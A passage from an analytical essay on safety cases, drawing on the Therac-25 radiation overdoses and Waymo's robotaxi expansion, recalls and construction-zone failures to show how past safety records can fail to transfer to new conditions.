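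At a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, a radiation therapy machine had treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first serious accident. In March 1986, an operator who had become fast with practice typed "x" for X-rays instead of "e" for electrons, then went back and corrected it. If an operator finished such a correction within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets, part of the software missed the change. The prescribed dose was 180 rads, and later simulations put the actual dose at 16,500 to 25,000. The patient died five months later. Three weeks after the first accident, a second patient received an overdose in the same way and also died.

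The site, the machine and its software had stayed the same, but the operator had become faster with practice. Tyler's two accident-free years weren't exchangeable with the weeks that followed, because such fast typing had been rare or absent before. AECL's engineers couldn't reproduce the fault until the hospital's physicist told them how quickly they had to type.

Novices could trigger the fault too. Leveson and Turner report that a Therac-20 used for teaching at the University of Chicago blew fuses and tripped breakers up to three times a week when new students arrived, then ran for months without trouble. A physicist there found that the students were triggering the same software fault by editing the screen in unusual ways. The Therac-20's hardware blocked the beam, so the fault was only a nuisance. The software's harmless record depended on hardware that AECL did not carry over when it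 reused the software.

These cases make it harder for the owner of A and B to rank conditions by danger. Experienced staff may learn to cut closer in front of a robot because it has always stopped, so they are not necessarily safer around it than newcomers.

The Therac-25 also shows how a claim of improvement can go wrong. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL modified the machines in September 1985 and told hospitals that its analysis showed a safety improvement of at least five orders of magnitude. That December, a modified machine gave a patient in Yakima, Washington, an overdose. Staff there didn't suspect the machine, partly because of AECL's statement, and AECL told them it knew of no similar injuries. An earlier AECL safety analysis had excluded residual software errors.

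Schäbe and Braband assume that the machines had given about 50,000 treatments by the day before the first overdose. If treatments were independent, that clean record puts an upper bound of about 1 in 17,000 on the overdose rate. They assume 100,000 treatments in total, and the six overdoses among them also give a rate of about 1 in 17,000. If those guesses are roughly right, the clean record was compatible with the actual overdose rate, and people had inferred more safety from it than it supported.

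Leveson and Turner conclude that safety is a quality of the system in which software is used, not of the software itself. In *The Therac-25*, a thirty-year retrospective, Leveson adds that software now often controls even the remaining hardware backups.

We can't estimate how often reuse goes wrong from two famous accidents, because successful reuse rarely leads to an inquiry. But in both accidents, the length of the old record gave no protection.

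### How a robotaxi company justifies a new city

Robotaxi companies have to explain their expansion to regulators, at least in California, so their reasoning is easier to study than that of warehouse or delivery robot companies. Waymo, which runs the largest US service, describes its approach in *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025), an announcement about five new cities in Florida and Texas. It compares its driving in each city with a "proven baseline" to check performance and find local peculiarities, refines the software if necessary, and validates it through real driving and simulation. Waymo begins driverless operation before it opens the service to the public.

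Waymo's argument has the same parts as the owner's safety case: a source record, a search for differences, an answer to each difference, and local evidence. But the announcement doesn't explain how close to the baseline a city has to be, or what would stop a launch. It also states that each new city has fewer local peculiarities, which would be good evidence for a high φ if Waymo published the number it found in each city.

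Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, calls the technology "highly transferable", citing experience, and adds that Waymo completes a validation process before any driverless operation in a new area. The permitted conditions cover all road types, speed limits and times of day, but exclude widespread snow or ice on the road. Apart from the map, the description of the operating conditions is the same one that regulators had approved for a smaller area. The filing also adds a new type of vehicle, so the area and the vehicle change at the same time.

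Some differences between cities are public. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Entering Boston & Sacramento* (2026) quotes the company on Boston's cobblestones, narrow alleyways and roundabouts. Waymo was also validating its newest system in some of the snowiest cities. Validating there first is sensible because a record from Phoenix can't cover snow.

Waymo reports 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had. The analysis covers Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) put the number of US cities at 15 and rising in August, and reported that the cars kept meeting situations they were not prepared for. For most of those cities, the safety claim therefore rests on evidence transferred from the five analyzed cities and whatever local validation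 the company did.

Other coverage describes problems that injury statistics don't capture. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarizes a CNN investigation which found that robotaxis may reduce many of the risks of human driving but disrupt emergency crews and have close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. Fire chiefs may therefore have good reason to object to robotaxis even in a city with few injury crashes.

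The most serious trouble came from road construction, which every city has. In June 2026, robotaxis were recalled after some had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). In November, California ordered Waymo off the state's freeways, and the company linked the order to construction zones on Highway 101 (KTVU, 2026, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*). Two weeks later, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles because some had entered closed freeway lanes and others hadn't stayed stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

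Comparing Boston with Phoenix would probably miss this kind of hazard, because construction zones differ more from week to week than from city to city. A freeway lane that was open during validation may be closed a month later. The January filing has another problem: the crash comparison it cites covers surface streets, while the permitted conditions include freeways. An assessor could have raised that mismatch as an undercutting defeater without knowing anything about Highway 101.

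The June and November recalls may involve different faults. But Hawkins (2026) notes in *The 5 Most Concerning Incidents Involving Waymo Vehicles* that some software fixes haven't solved the problem. A fix alone therefore doesn't justify near-certainty that the new version is no worse in the conditions where the old one failed.

CBT News lists a Waymo vehicle that passed a stopped school bus in Atlanta in October 2025 and 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas that December. The Atlanta incident, like the near misses beside the cold-store door in the earlier example, was a reason to look for the same hazard everywhere else.
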